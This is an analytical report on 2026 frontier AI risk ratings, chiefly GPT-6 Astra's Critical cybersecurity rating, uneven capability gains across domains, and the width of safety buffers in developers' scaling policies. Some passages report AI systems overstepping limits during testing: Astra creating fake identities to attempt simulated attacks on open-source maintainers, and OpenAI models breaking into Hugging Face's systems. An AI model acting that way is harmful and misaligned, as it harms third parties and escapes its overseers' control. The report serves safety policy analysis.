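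The ordinary version would review and patch code but would not write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real by using it. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue, a less restricted setting for verified users. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it later through Daybreak Blue. In November, it launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

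The Critical rating applied only to the largest model. On September 22, OpenAI rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 family.

### Whether the framework worked

OpenAI presents the episode as evidence that its framework works as intended. It had published the first version in December 2023, well before any model came near these levels, so it would know what to do when one did. After Astra's results came in, the company told the public within a day, tightened security around a model still in development, and delayed parts of its training and release. It then decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It also argues that defenders should have such models early, so they can repair flaws before attackers find them.

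Much of this is correct. The August finding changed how OpenAI handled the model, and outsiders could trace the change to a published rule, which they could not do with Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April.

Press criticism focused on the decision to release Astra at all. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, complained in the headline that OpenAI "releases it anyway" because of "years of research and big bets". In OpenAI's announcement, that last phrase describes how the company built Astra, not why it was releasing it. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket objected that the announcement left out independent tests, described in the system card, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers.

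The argument that four weeks were too few rests mainly on OpenAI's own account. The framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, yet in August OpenAI had to suspend internal use of the model that was already under way without them. OpenAI also published the formal rating only two days before the release and the system card on release day, which left outsiders almost no time to examine the evidence. OpenAI was still finding jailbreaks during those four weeks, and more time might have turned up others, though no amount of testing could guarantee that none remained.

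However, OpenAI had been building its safeguards against hacking since February and adding to them with each launch. Four weeks was enough time to strengthen those safeguards, though probably not to build them from scratch. OpenAI also withheld the most dangerous functions from the public. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Astra's development than to its release. Whether the release was safe enough depends on how well the safeguards hold, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and leadership made that judgement.

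### What GPT-6.2 Astra changed

In late September OpenAI pulled a new model release over security worries, and GPT-6.1 looked likely to be late (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). The next Astra release was GPT-6.2 on November 17, which OpenAI also rated Critical.

Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had cut its prices by a fifth, so if AISI's cost estimates follow list prices, GPT-6.2 Astra also needed only about half as many tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

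Both models succeeded in every completed run, so the range cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking. AISI had expected its hardest test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

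## How unevenly capabilities advanced across risk domains

GPT-6 Astra holds three different ratings at once. OpenAI places it at Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, which covers the ability to speed up AI research. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic rated their main models from o1 onwards. (It leaves out Google DeepMind, whose alert thresholds have no close equivalent at the other two companies.)

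| Model | Date | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research | Feb 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Known weapons: not ruled out | No threshold in main policy | Below threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | Jul–Aug 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
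| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Known weapons: not ruled out. Novel weapons: below | No threshold in main policy, but release restricted | Below threshold |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | High | High | Below High (not tested) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | Known weapons: treated as reached. Novel weapons: below | Lower of two tiers in a separate framework | Below threshold |
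| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Jul 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | Known weapons: reached. Novel weapons: below | No threshold in main policy | Below threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |

Anthropic has two biology thresholds. The lower one covers known weapons and is close to the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out Claude Opus 4 having reached in 2025. The higher one covers a model's ability to help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make novel weapons far deadlier than COVID-19.

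At OpenAI, biology led at first. It reached Medium in September 2024 with o1-preview, five months before hacking, and High in July 2025, about seven months before hacking. OpenAI revised its levels between those two steps, so the levels before and after the revision are not strictly equivalent. Hacking then overtook biology, reaching Critical in September 2026, when biology was still at High after more than 13 months. AI research has never reached High.

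Anthropic's rows in the table do not show its largest jump, which was in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. The jump changed no rating because Anthropic's main safety policy had no threshold for hacking ability.

### The same models in two domains

Ratings depend on where each company sets its thresholds, but comparing the same two models on tests in both domains avoids that problem. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview was about 5.5 logits better than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave both models three automated biology tests.

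| Biology test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

The Firefox figure overstates the hacking gain, and the two long tasks leave little room for improvement. But these problems are unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference.

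On one biology test, Mythos Preview did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening DNA suppliers apply to orders. Anthropic reported the best score from several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, so refusals probably don't explain the drop. Mythos Preview could meet either requirement but not reliably both. Opus 4.6 had the same weakness, so the lower score doesn't mean the new model had lost an important ability.

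Evidence on novel weapons came mostly from human experts. More than a dozen specialists worked with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. If a third of the experts had given a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a sign that the model might have reached the higher threshold. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found serious gaps in even the best plans and judged the results to be in line with those from earlier models.

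Mythos Preview improved in some parts of biology. PhD biologists used it to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. There were 18 possible errors, any of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's threshold for notable ability was fewer than 1.8 errors. The model also scored in the top quarter when compared with 57 human specialists at predicting how RNA sequences would function and designing better ones.

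Anthropic has since become less sure about novel weapons. In June it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold.

OpenAI's step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was just as uneven. In Irregular's tests, average success on multi-stage attacks more than doubled, to 59%. On virology troubleshooting, OpenAI reported 55.5% for Sol in July and, on a slightly smaller set of questions, 55.8% for Astra in September. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, Sol scored 43.5% and Astra 41.4%, both below the 54% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability.

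Astra refused more questions than earlier models did, which lowers its scores. On the tacit knowledge test, it scored 63% as marked and 90% if every refusal counts as correct. But even with refusals counted as correct, it scored only 63% on virology and 45% on faulty protocols. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for High are saturated, so these results may understate progress. SecureBio measured a clear gain one generation earlier, when Sol beat GPT-5.5 by about nine points on a set of hard biology questions.

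OpenAI's tests for Critical capability in biology involve designing new proteins and DNA, and Sol fell well short on two of the three. In one, it beat a free DNA-design program 13.7% of the time against a bar of 90%, about as often as GPT-5.5 did. In the other, each question had five candidate proteins, only one of which bound to its target. Sol succeeded within four attempts on 7.6% of questions, against a bar of 30%. The models were not told how many of the five would bind. Someone who knew there was exactly one could guess it within four independent attempts 59% of the time, so the low score may partly reflect the missing information. OpenAI retired those two tests in September and added three others. Astra was below the bar on all three new tests and on the protein test that OpenAI kept.

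### How threshold heights distort the table

A model with equal ability in every domain could still have uneven ratings, because the thresholds are not equally high. High in biology means helping a novice with a known biological threat, while High in hacking means removing a bottleneck on large-scale attacks. Nobody has a unit for comparing the two, so biology's seven-month lead could be due to a lower threshold.

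The standard of proof also differs between domains. OpenAI still calls its High rating in biology precautionary and says laboratory studies may overturn it. But Astra's Critical rating followed working exploits against a browser and an operating system. If OpenAI had required a comparable demonstration in biology, probably no model in the table would have reached High.

How uneven capabilities appear across domains also depends on how companies interpret their own thresholds. Anthropic concedes that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already give significant help to the people its higher biology threshold describes. It says the threshold is meant to capture a much bigger change, comparable to having a world-leading expert constantly available, and that it will probably revise the wording. OpenAI applied its Critical hacking definition more loosely than written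 when it rated Astra. Both interpretations are defensible, but Anthropic's makes the biology threshold harder to reach and OpenAI's makes the hacking threshold easier to reach, so they would produce a gap between the domains even if models were equally capable in both.

The ratings alone are therefore poor evidence of uneven ability. The paired test scores are better, and they show that hacking ability advanced faster than ability in the other domains in 2026.

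### Why hacking moved faster

Developers put a lot of effort into programming, and exploit development is a kind of programming. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' scores in individual subjects with their general scores. In most generations, the models are better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general ability predicts. The mathematics gap has narrowed to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which suggests that developers can close such gaps by working on them.

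This fits the account of Carlini and colleagues, who attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and independence. An equal effort on code would be less useful to someone growing a virus.

Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts, each reliably graded. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit has read a secret file, but to check a protocol for growing a virus, someone has to carry it out, which may take weeks. Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from within individual domains. In biology, Mythos Preview did well at RNA design, where it had data to fit and an automatic score, and badly at judging which research plans were workable. In AI research, it could speed up programs far beyond the human benchmarks, but Anthropic's staff said it struggled to manage ambiguous week-long projects.

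However, automatic checking alone isn't enough for rapid progress. A computer also scores OpenAI's DNA-design test, but results have hardly improved over several generations of models. Developers may not have trained for that skill, or there may be too little biology data. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show which explanation is right.

Text also cannot give people physical skill, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed in 2025. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, but it needs a person to do laboratory work. This limits how much harm a model can do in biology, but it can't explain the flat scores on written biology tests, which involve no laboratory work.

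### The evidence for a single general ability

Statistical studies of benchmark scores seem to contradict this unevenness, because they find that models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If all the scores rise and fall together, one such sum captures nearly all of that variation.

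In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied this method to 19 models with results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. One component explained 90% of the variation, and the next about 7%. In human intelligence tests, the leading component typically explains 40% to 60%. Krakauer also cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

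Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a broader and harder set of tests and puts the share at about half. The only other component that stood out from noise, and then barely, was a tendency to be good at using software tools but weak at vision and mathematics. The five models that showed this tendency most were all versions of Claude. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

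The pattern extends to hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' general ability with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about such knowledge. The correlation was 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. Squaring these figures shows that general ability can account for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in scores.

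Those questions are multiple choice, so they test knowledge, not the ability to build an exploit. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose general ability rises 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. Each model's hacking ability typically differs from its general ability by 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress. If releases are spread evenly over a period in which general ability rises by R points, then

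share explained by general ability = (R²/12) / (R²/12 + 4²)

General ability explains 90% of the differences in hacking over three years, where R is 42, but only 20% over six months, where R is 7. The models are equally uneven over both periods.

So the general factor can be real and still be of little use for predicting which domain will cross a threshold next. It gives a good idea of how a 2026 model will compare with a 2023 one, but a developer deciding on safeguards has to compare a new model with one that is a few months old. Over that span, a lead of several months in one domain can outweigh the general trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview had a seven-month lead in hacking.

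The general factor may also have weakened since reasoning models arrived. When Krakauer split the models by period and used four of the tests, the leading component explained 92% of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% after September 2024. Krakauer treats the drop as provisional because the later period has only four models. With so few models, the leading component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, because four models can differ in at most three independent ways.

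### Cheaper models with High ratings

On May 5, 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's Instant models, which answer quickly with little reasoning, to get a High rating, which it received in both biology and hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the hacking tests used a much higher reasoning setting than customers would get. At that setting, the model roughly matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model already rated High.

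GPT-5.5 Instant's results were uneven. It completed 10 of 13 scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range, one more than GPT-5.4 Thinking and two fewer than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It failed a basic exercise in communicating with a compromised machine, which all three comparison models passed, but it passed the harder version. It scored below the expert level on two of four biology tests and passed a third only if refusals counted as correct. OpenAI still rated it High in biology, which again shows how precautionary that rating is.

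In July, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna became the first smaller members of an OpenAI model family to reach High in any domain. Both were rated High in biology and hacking, like the larger Sol. On hacking challenges, OpenAI found that Terra beat GPT-5.5 and that Luna, the cheapest of the three, beat GPT-5.4. OpenAI's leading model had High-level hacking ability in February, and its cheapest new model had it five months later. GPT-6 Astra reached the top level in hacking, but GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the cheaper models that followed it in September, were rated High, one level below.

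### What simple triggers would miss

Testing only a developer's largest model can be enough while that model is below a threshold. OpenAI concluded that Terra and Luna had not reached the Critical threshold because Sol had not reached it and they were weaker than Sol on the related hacking tests. But once the largest model crosses a threshold, a smaller one could be on either side of it, and only testing can show which. OpenAI did test Terra and Luna, and it tailored their safeguards to what they could do.

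Even the assumption that a small model is no more capable than a larger one has exceptions. The small o3-mini beat o1 in experts' comparisons of biology answers, and o4-mini solved more of Irregular's medium hacking challenges than o3 did. Terra also scored higher than Sol on a tacit knowledge test, though this may be luck because the test had only 60 questions. A developer can also release a small model first, as OpenAI did with o3-mini, which leaves no larger model from the same generation to test.

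Training computation is a convenient trigger because a developer knows it before running any tests. Among the models in *Safetywashing*, it correlated with hazardous knowledge about as closely as general ability did, at 83% to 91%. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve and smaller models match older large ones. If Luna took less computation to train than GPT-5.4, it would have fallen below a threshold set at GPT-5.4's level. Training computation also doesn't show how long a model will reason, which made a large difference to GPT-5.5 Instant.

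A general score can warn that capabilities have changed. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's general index, so an alert tied to that index would have triggered in April. It could not have shown that the danger was in hacking, or that biology capabilities had barely changed. Four months earlier, such an alert might not have triggered for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored far higher than GPT-5 on OpenAI's hacking challenges but stayed on trend in METR's time horizon tests.

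OpenAI skipped the AI self-improvement tests for GPT-5.5 Instant because the model had scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. That was reasonable, since GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below the High threshold for self-improvement. It would have been a bad reason to skip the hacking tests, because GPT-5.5 Thinking had already reached the High threshold for hacking.

Separate indexes for each domain would be more informative. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a method that keeps the general index's estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope, then recalculates the models' abilities using only scores from the chosen domain. For hacking, Epoch AI had to add benchmarks that the general index lacks. A biology index would be harder to build because it would depend on the quality of the available tests, and OpenAI already suspects that half of its biology tests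 for the High level are saturated.

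## Whether safety margins and threshold spacing were wide enough

A model can make several months' worth of progress in one risk domain and almost none in another, so a developer may get little notice before it crosses a particular threshold. Developers protect themselves by setting a warning point below the threshold, which leaves a safety buffer, and by spacing thresholds far enough apart to prepare for the next one after reaching the last. Anthropic once specified the size of its buffer, which can be compared with the jumps that came later.

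### The original design

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says that a company trying to stop just short of a threshold may overshoot it, because companies train models in a few discrete sizes and serious tests take time. Anthropic (2023) therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to have the tests raise an alarm when reaching the threshold would still take a sixfold increase in effective compute.

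If a model scores just under the alarm level, its effective compute may rise fourfold before the next test. The threshold is sixfold above the alarm, so a factor of 1.5 would remain, and Anthropic could use that margin to finish its tests while training continued.

Under the policy, if a test gave a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the company had protections against theft in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access and consider deleting the model. Anthropic also promised to define each level before training models at the level below it, and thought that higher levels might need a test at every doubling or a wider buffer.

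Google DeepMind (2024) adopted a similar plan eight months later, with tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It promised "an adequate safety buffer" but did not specify its size. OpenAI's first framework had called for tests after every doubling of effective compute.

### How the buffer lost its number

Anthropic had trouble following its own policy in the first year, according to an October 2024 review included in its running log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no way to predict a buffer with confidence. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and one round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic considered the missing buffer a minimal risk at a time when "capability improvements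 happen more smoothly with scale", but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

The second version of the policy, published the same day, dropped the sixfold figure. It required Anthropic to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, without defining how far that was. It kept the fourfold trigger but allowed post-training improvements to build up for six months instead of three. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a lightly revised edition, the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

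The same document estimates that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used for training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and post-training improvements added roughly another 3. Multiplied together, that is about 35-fold a year. At these rates, computation and algorithms alone give a 3.4-fold rise in six months, too little to set off the fourfold trigger. With post-training improvements included, the rise is 5.9-fold, compared with 2.4-fold over three months. Ordinary progress could therefore have used up almost all of the old sixfold buffer during the longer interval.

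The factor of 3 for post-training was an informal guess, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the 2024 changes, suggests it may be too high. The post accepts a six-month interval between tests for the models of the time but not for models close to a threshold. It also notes that because Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, it could check after five and a half months, find no test due, and check again two months later.

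In the discussion under the post, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team concedes that the company had significantly under-elicited its models, but argues that they were too far from the thresholds for this to matter. That is a fair defence of the 2024 results, but it gets weaker as each generation approaches the thresholds, because the same elicitation error makes up a larger share of the remaining distance.

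Another commenter argues that the 2023 policy had no safety buffer if the tasks in its warning test were as hard as the tasks that defined its autonomy threshold. The policy set that threshold at 50% success on a kind of task that takes an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic used five tasks of that kind as the warning test. A model that can do exactly half of such tasks would solve two or fewer of the five about half the time, and so look safe. Anthropic gave the model ten tries at each task and counted the task as solved if one try succeeded. This made the test more sensitive, but nobody had measured by how much.

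Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, moved further from fixed margins. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It no longer lists safeguards for future capability levels in advance, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0 does not include that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

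Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significant added risk. These analyses may be more informative than a passing test result, but they don't replace a safety buffer, because the company writes them after it has the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds as a buffer. They should go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the thresholds. It can also raise a threshold if a model sets it off while still far from the critical level. In April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the company added a lower set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons of mass destruction and for AI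 research and misalignment, but none for hacking.

OpenAI had removed its Low and Medium levels a year earlier. Its 2025 framework, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), keeps only High, for a significant increase in an existing risk, and Critical, for a kind of threat with no precedent. Low and Medium models had never needed special safeguards, so the change removed no protection, but it did remove a public sign of how close a model was to High. A model rated below High could now have no hacking ability or be a month from the threshold.

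| Framework | When the developer tests or reports | Buffer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4× effective compute and every 3 months | 6× effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6× effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Adequate", no size given |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After 4× effective compute or 6 months of post-training gains | "Sufficiently far", no size given |
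| OpenAI, 2025 | Before any deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold | No size given |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Report every 3–6 months, plus analyses of much stronger models | No size given |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first release and after material changes | Alert threshold, no size given |

### When a margin is wide enough

Two requirements have to hold for a threshold system to work:

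margin ≥ jump since the last test + elicitation error

warning time ≥ time needed to build safeguards

The safety margin has to cover the worst case, in which the last model scored just below the alarm level. Elicitation error may have made that model's score lower than its true ability, and the next model adds a capability jump on top. If the error and the jump together exceed the margin, the new model will be past the threshold before anyone tests it.

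Warning time runs from the alarm until someone could misuse or steal a model that is past the threshold. A company can lengthen it by postponing a release, but that can't fix a margin that was too narrow, because the company already has the dangerous model on its own computers.

Claude Mythos Preview makes a useful test case for the margin, though only as an illustration. Anthropic's main policy had no hacking threshold in April 2026, and the sixfold buffer had been gone for eighteen months. Suppose that both had existed, and that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, which is roughly Anthropic's 2024 estimate without post-training. A rise by any factor then takes

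months = 12 × ln(factor) / ln(12)

Effective compute takes 6.7 months to grow fourfold and 8.7 months to grow sixfold, the size of the safety margin. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, and it came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on trend, Mythos Preview made nine months of progress in one step, equivalent to a 6.4-fold rise in effective compute. A jump of that size from just under the alarm would have ended slightly past the threshold, even if testing had revealed the model's full capabilities.

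The result depends on how fast effective compute grows, because faster growth uses up a given factor sooner. The table repeats the calculation with two other rates. The ninefold rate comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which uses it as a worked example, not a measurement, to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean. The 35-fold rate includes post-training.

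| Growth in effective compute per year | 4× step | 6× margin | Margin compared with a 9-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 0.8 months to spare |
| 12× | 6.7 months | 8.7 months | 0.3 months short |
| 35× | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 3.0 months short |

The uncertainty about the size of the jump matters more than the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the lead was 3 to 13 months, which puts the whole step at 5 to 15 months. At twelvefold growth a year, that is a 2.8-fold to 22-fold rise. In every row of the table, the sixfold margin covers a 5-month jump but falls more than five months short of a 15-month one. The old buffer might therefore have been comfortable or, measured in months, little more than half as wide as it needed to be.

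The conversion assumes that one month of progress on Epoch AI's hacking index corresponds to one month of growth in effective compute, which nobody has established. The index reflects everything that makes models better at hacking, including post-training, which is a reason to prefer the bottom row. But the 35-fold figure describes 2018 to 2024 and may have been too high even then. The calculation also assumes that the previous model was on trend. Opus 4.6 was well behind the best rival at building exploits, so Anthropic's own step would be longer than nine months.

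Some critics prefer to date Mythos Preview two months later. That would shorten its lead to five months and lengthen the gap since Opus 4.6 to four, so the total would still be nine months.

Elicitation error, in which testers underestimate a model's capabilities, narrows the safety margin. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, underestimating a model by the equivalent of one doubling uses up 3.3 months of the margin, and any jump longer than about 5.3 months would exceed what remains. An error of that size is plausible, given how much GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory errors rose with better tools, and OpenAI's framework treats every test result as a lower bound on capability.

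The original design also guaranteed little warning time. In the worst case, a fourfold step left a margin of only 1.5 times, which twelvefold annual growth would use up in about two months. A company that wanted more time to build safeguards would have had to stop training.

### How long the warnings lasted

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are the best available record of how far apart thresholds have been in practice. Deep research reached Medium on February 25, 2025. About a year later, in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High. About six months after that, in early August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and it confirmed the rating on September 1.

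OpenAI therefore had a little over half as long to prepare between High and Critical as it had between Medium and High. This doesn't prove that hacking ability sped up, since OpenAI rewrote its levels in between and never claimed that they were equally far apart. On July 9 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, and only four weeks later it could not say the same of Astra.

The best record of how long safeguards take comes from Anthropic's third level, ASL-3. In September 2023, Anthropic was preparing those measures and expected the limits to matter "in the next year or two". In October 2024, according to Anthropic's log, teams were still building them, including filters that score an answer as the model generates it, slower checks for misuse afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4 became the first model to run under the full standard on May 22, 2025,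 twenty months after the first date and seven after the second.

Both figures are longer than the minimum time needed, since Anthropic had no fixed deadline for most of that period, and some of the security work would have gone ahead anyway. But Anthropic expected the security half alone to occupy 5% to 10% of its employees, and no company can hire and organise that many people in a few weeks. Even seven months is far longer than the two months the original buffer guaranteed, and about as long as OpenAI's whole interval between High and Critical.

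Anthropic's safeguards were ready in 2025 because the company had begun work on them long before any alarm. OpenAI's release safeguards for Astra were also ready because the company had begun early, and it had been strengthening them since February 2026.

OpenAI was less well prepared inside the company. Its 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI suspended some internal work on Astra in August because of the threshold, but staff had been using the model before the stricter rules applied.

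### What delay could and could not fix

Companies made up for thin margins by restricting or delaying models. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's training and release. Developers can also use stopgaps that are quicker to put in place than a full set of new safeguards. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy allowed it to pass requests in a dangerous domain to a weaker model. Anthropic later did this with requests to Claude Fable 5 that looked like hacking.

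In biology, the precautionary rule of 2025 effectively widened the buffer. Anthropic acknowledged that it might apply the stronger safeguards long before any model was demonstrably close to the threshold. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models had probably not reached the threshold when the safeguards took effect. The margin was therefore probably wide enough, although nobody had planned its width.

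Delaying a release gives less protection against what happens before it. By February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. It announced the model six weeks later. The policy's rule about publishing an analysis within 30 days would not have covered the model's hacking ability, because the rule applies to risks from the policy's listed thresholds, which don't include hacking. Version 3.4 limits the rule for internal models to misalignment and automated research.

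Google DeepMind likewise requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, though it requires protection against theft during development. This is reasonable if the danger is a malicious customer, because a company's own researchers are few and it knows who they are. That reasoning doesn't cover a model that causes harm on its own during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

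Saturated tests also weakened the safety margins. A margin is useful only if the developer can tell a model just below the alarm level from one far above it, and Anthropic had largely lost that ability in biology by 2025 and in AI research by April 2026.

Anthropic also changed its AI research thresholds as models approached them. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0, released two weeks later, removed that threshold. A new sabotage threshold covers some of the same dangers, but the remaining research threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, is much higher. A year earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define each level's successor in advance. It now says that earlier or more easily measured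 research thresholds might be sensible, and admits that the current one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The largest jump was in hacking, which Anthropic had moved out of its threshold system. The 2023 policy counted cyberattacks among the kinds of catastrophic misuse that could bring a model under ASL-3, and required expert red-teamers to test for them before release. In October 2024, the company moved hacking to a list of abilities that needed more investigation but had no threshold. The 2026 versions have no row for it. The 2025 edition had suggested "phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking ability, which is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But no rule required the company to do this, and without a threshold there was no safety margin to measure.

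### What wider margins would cost

The obvious remedy is a larger buffer. If growth is twelvefold a year, covering the longest jump in Epoch AI's range requires a 22-fold buffer, or about 45-fold to also allow for a twofold elicitation error. With ordinary progress, an alarm set that low would go off about a year and a half before any model reached the threshold.

If the alarm switched on every safeguard, filters would block legitimate scientific and security work for eighteen months on models that didn't need them. Outsiders would also learn very little from the rating, because every leading model would have set off the alarm. And testers would have to predict a danger from much weaker skills, a kind of prediction Anthropic gave up on in 2024.

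A wide margin is much easier to justify if the first warning only prompts developers to start building safeguards, and a second warning, with a narrower margin, prompts them to turn those safeguards on. Building early takes engineers' time but doesn't inconvenience users. OpenAI's February 2025 warning about biology worked roughly this way, 142 days before its first High rating, though it was a judgement rather than a preset level. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels could serve the same purpose, but each level already requires safeguards proportionate to the risk.

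Extra levels help only if they are further apart than the jumps between models. A new level four months of progress below a threshold would give timely warning of a series of small steps, like those from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and 5.1, but not of a model that advances nine months at once.

A single margin for every domain is also hard to justify after 2026. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, hacking ability advanced by months' worth of progress, while scores on the automated biology tests hardly changed. Anthropic's effective-compute measure could have obscured this difference, because under its 2025 policy the company planned to track it on a weighted mix of relevant material, such as coding and science. Suppose a model gains nine months of progress in hacking and one month in biology. With equal weights, the average is five months. At twelvefold annual growth, that is a 2.8-fold rise,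 which is below the fourfold trigger for testing. The official in charge of the policy could still order a test, but would need some other reason to suspect a jump.

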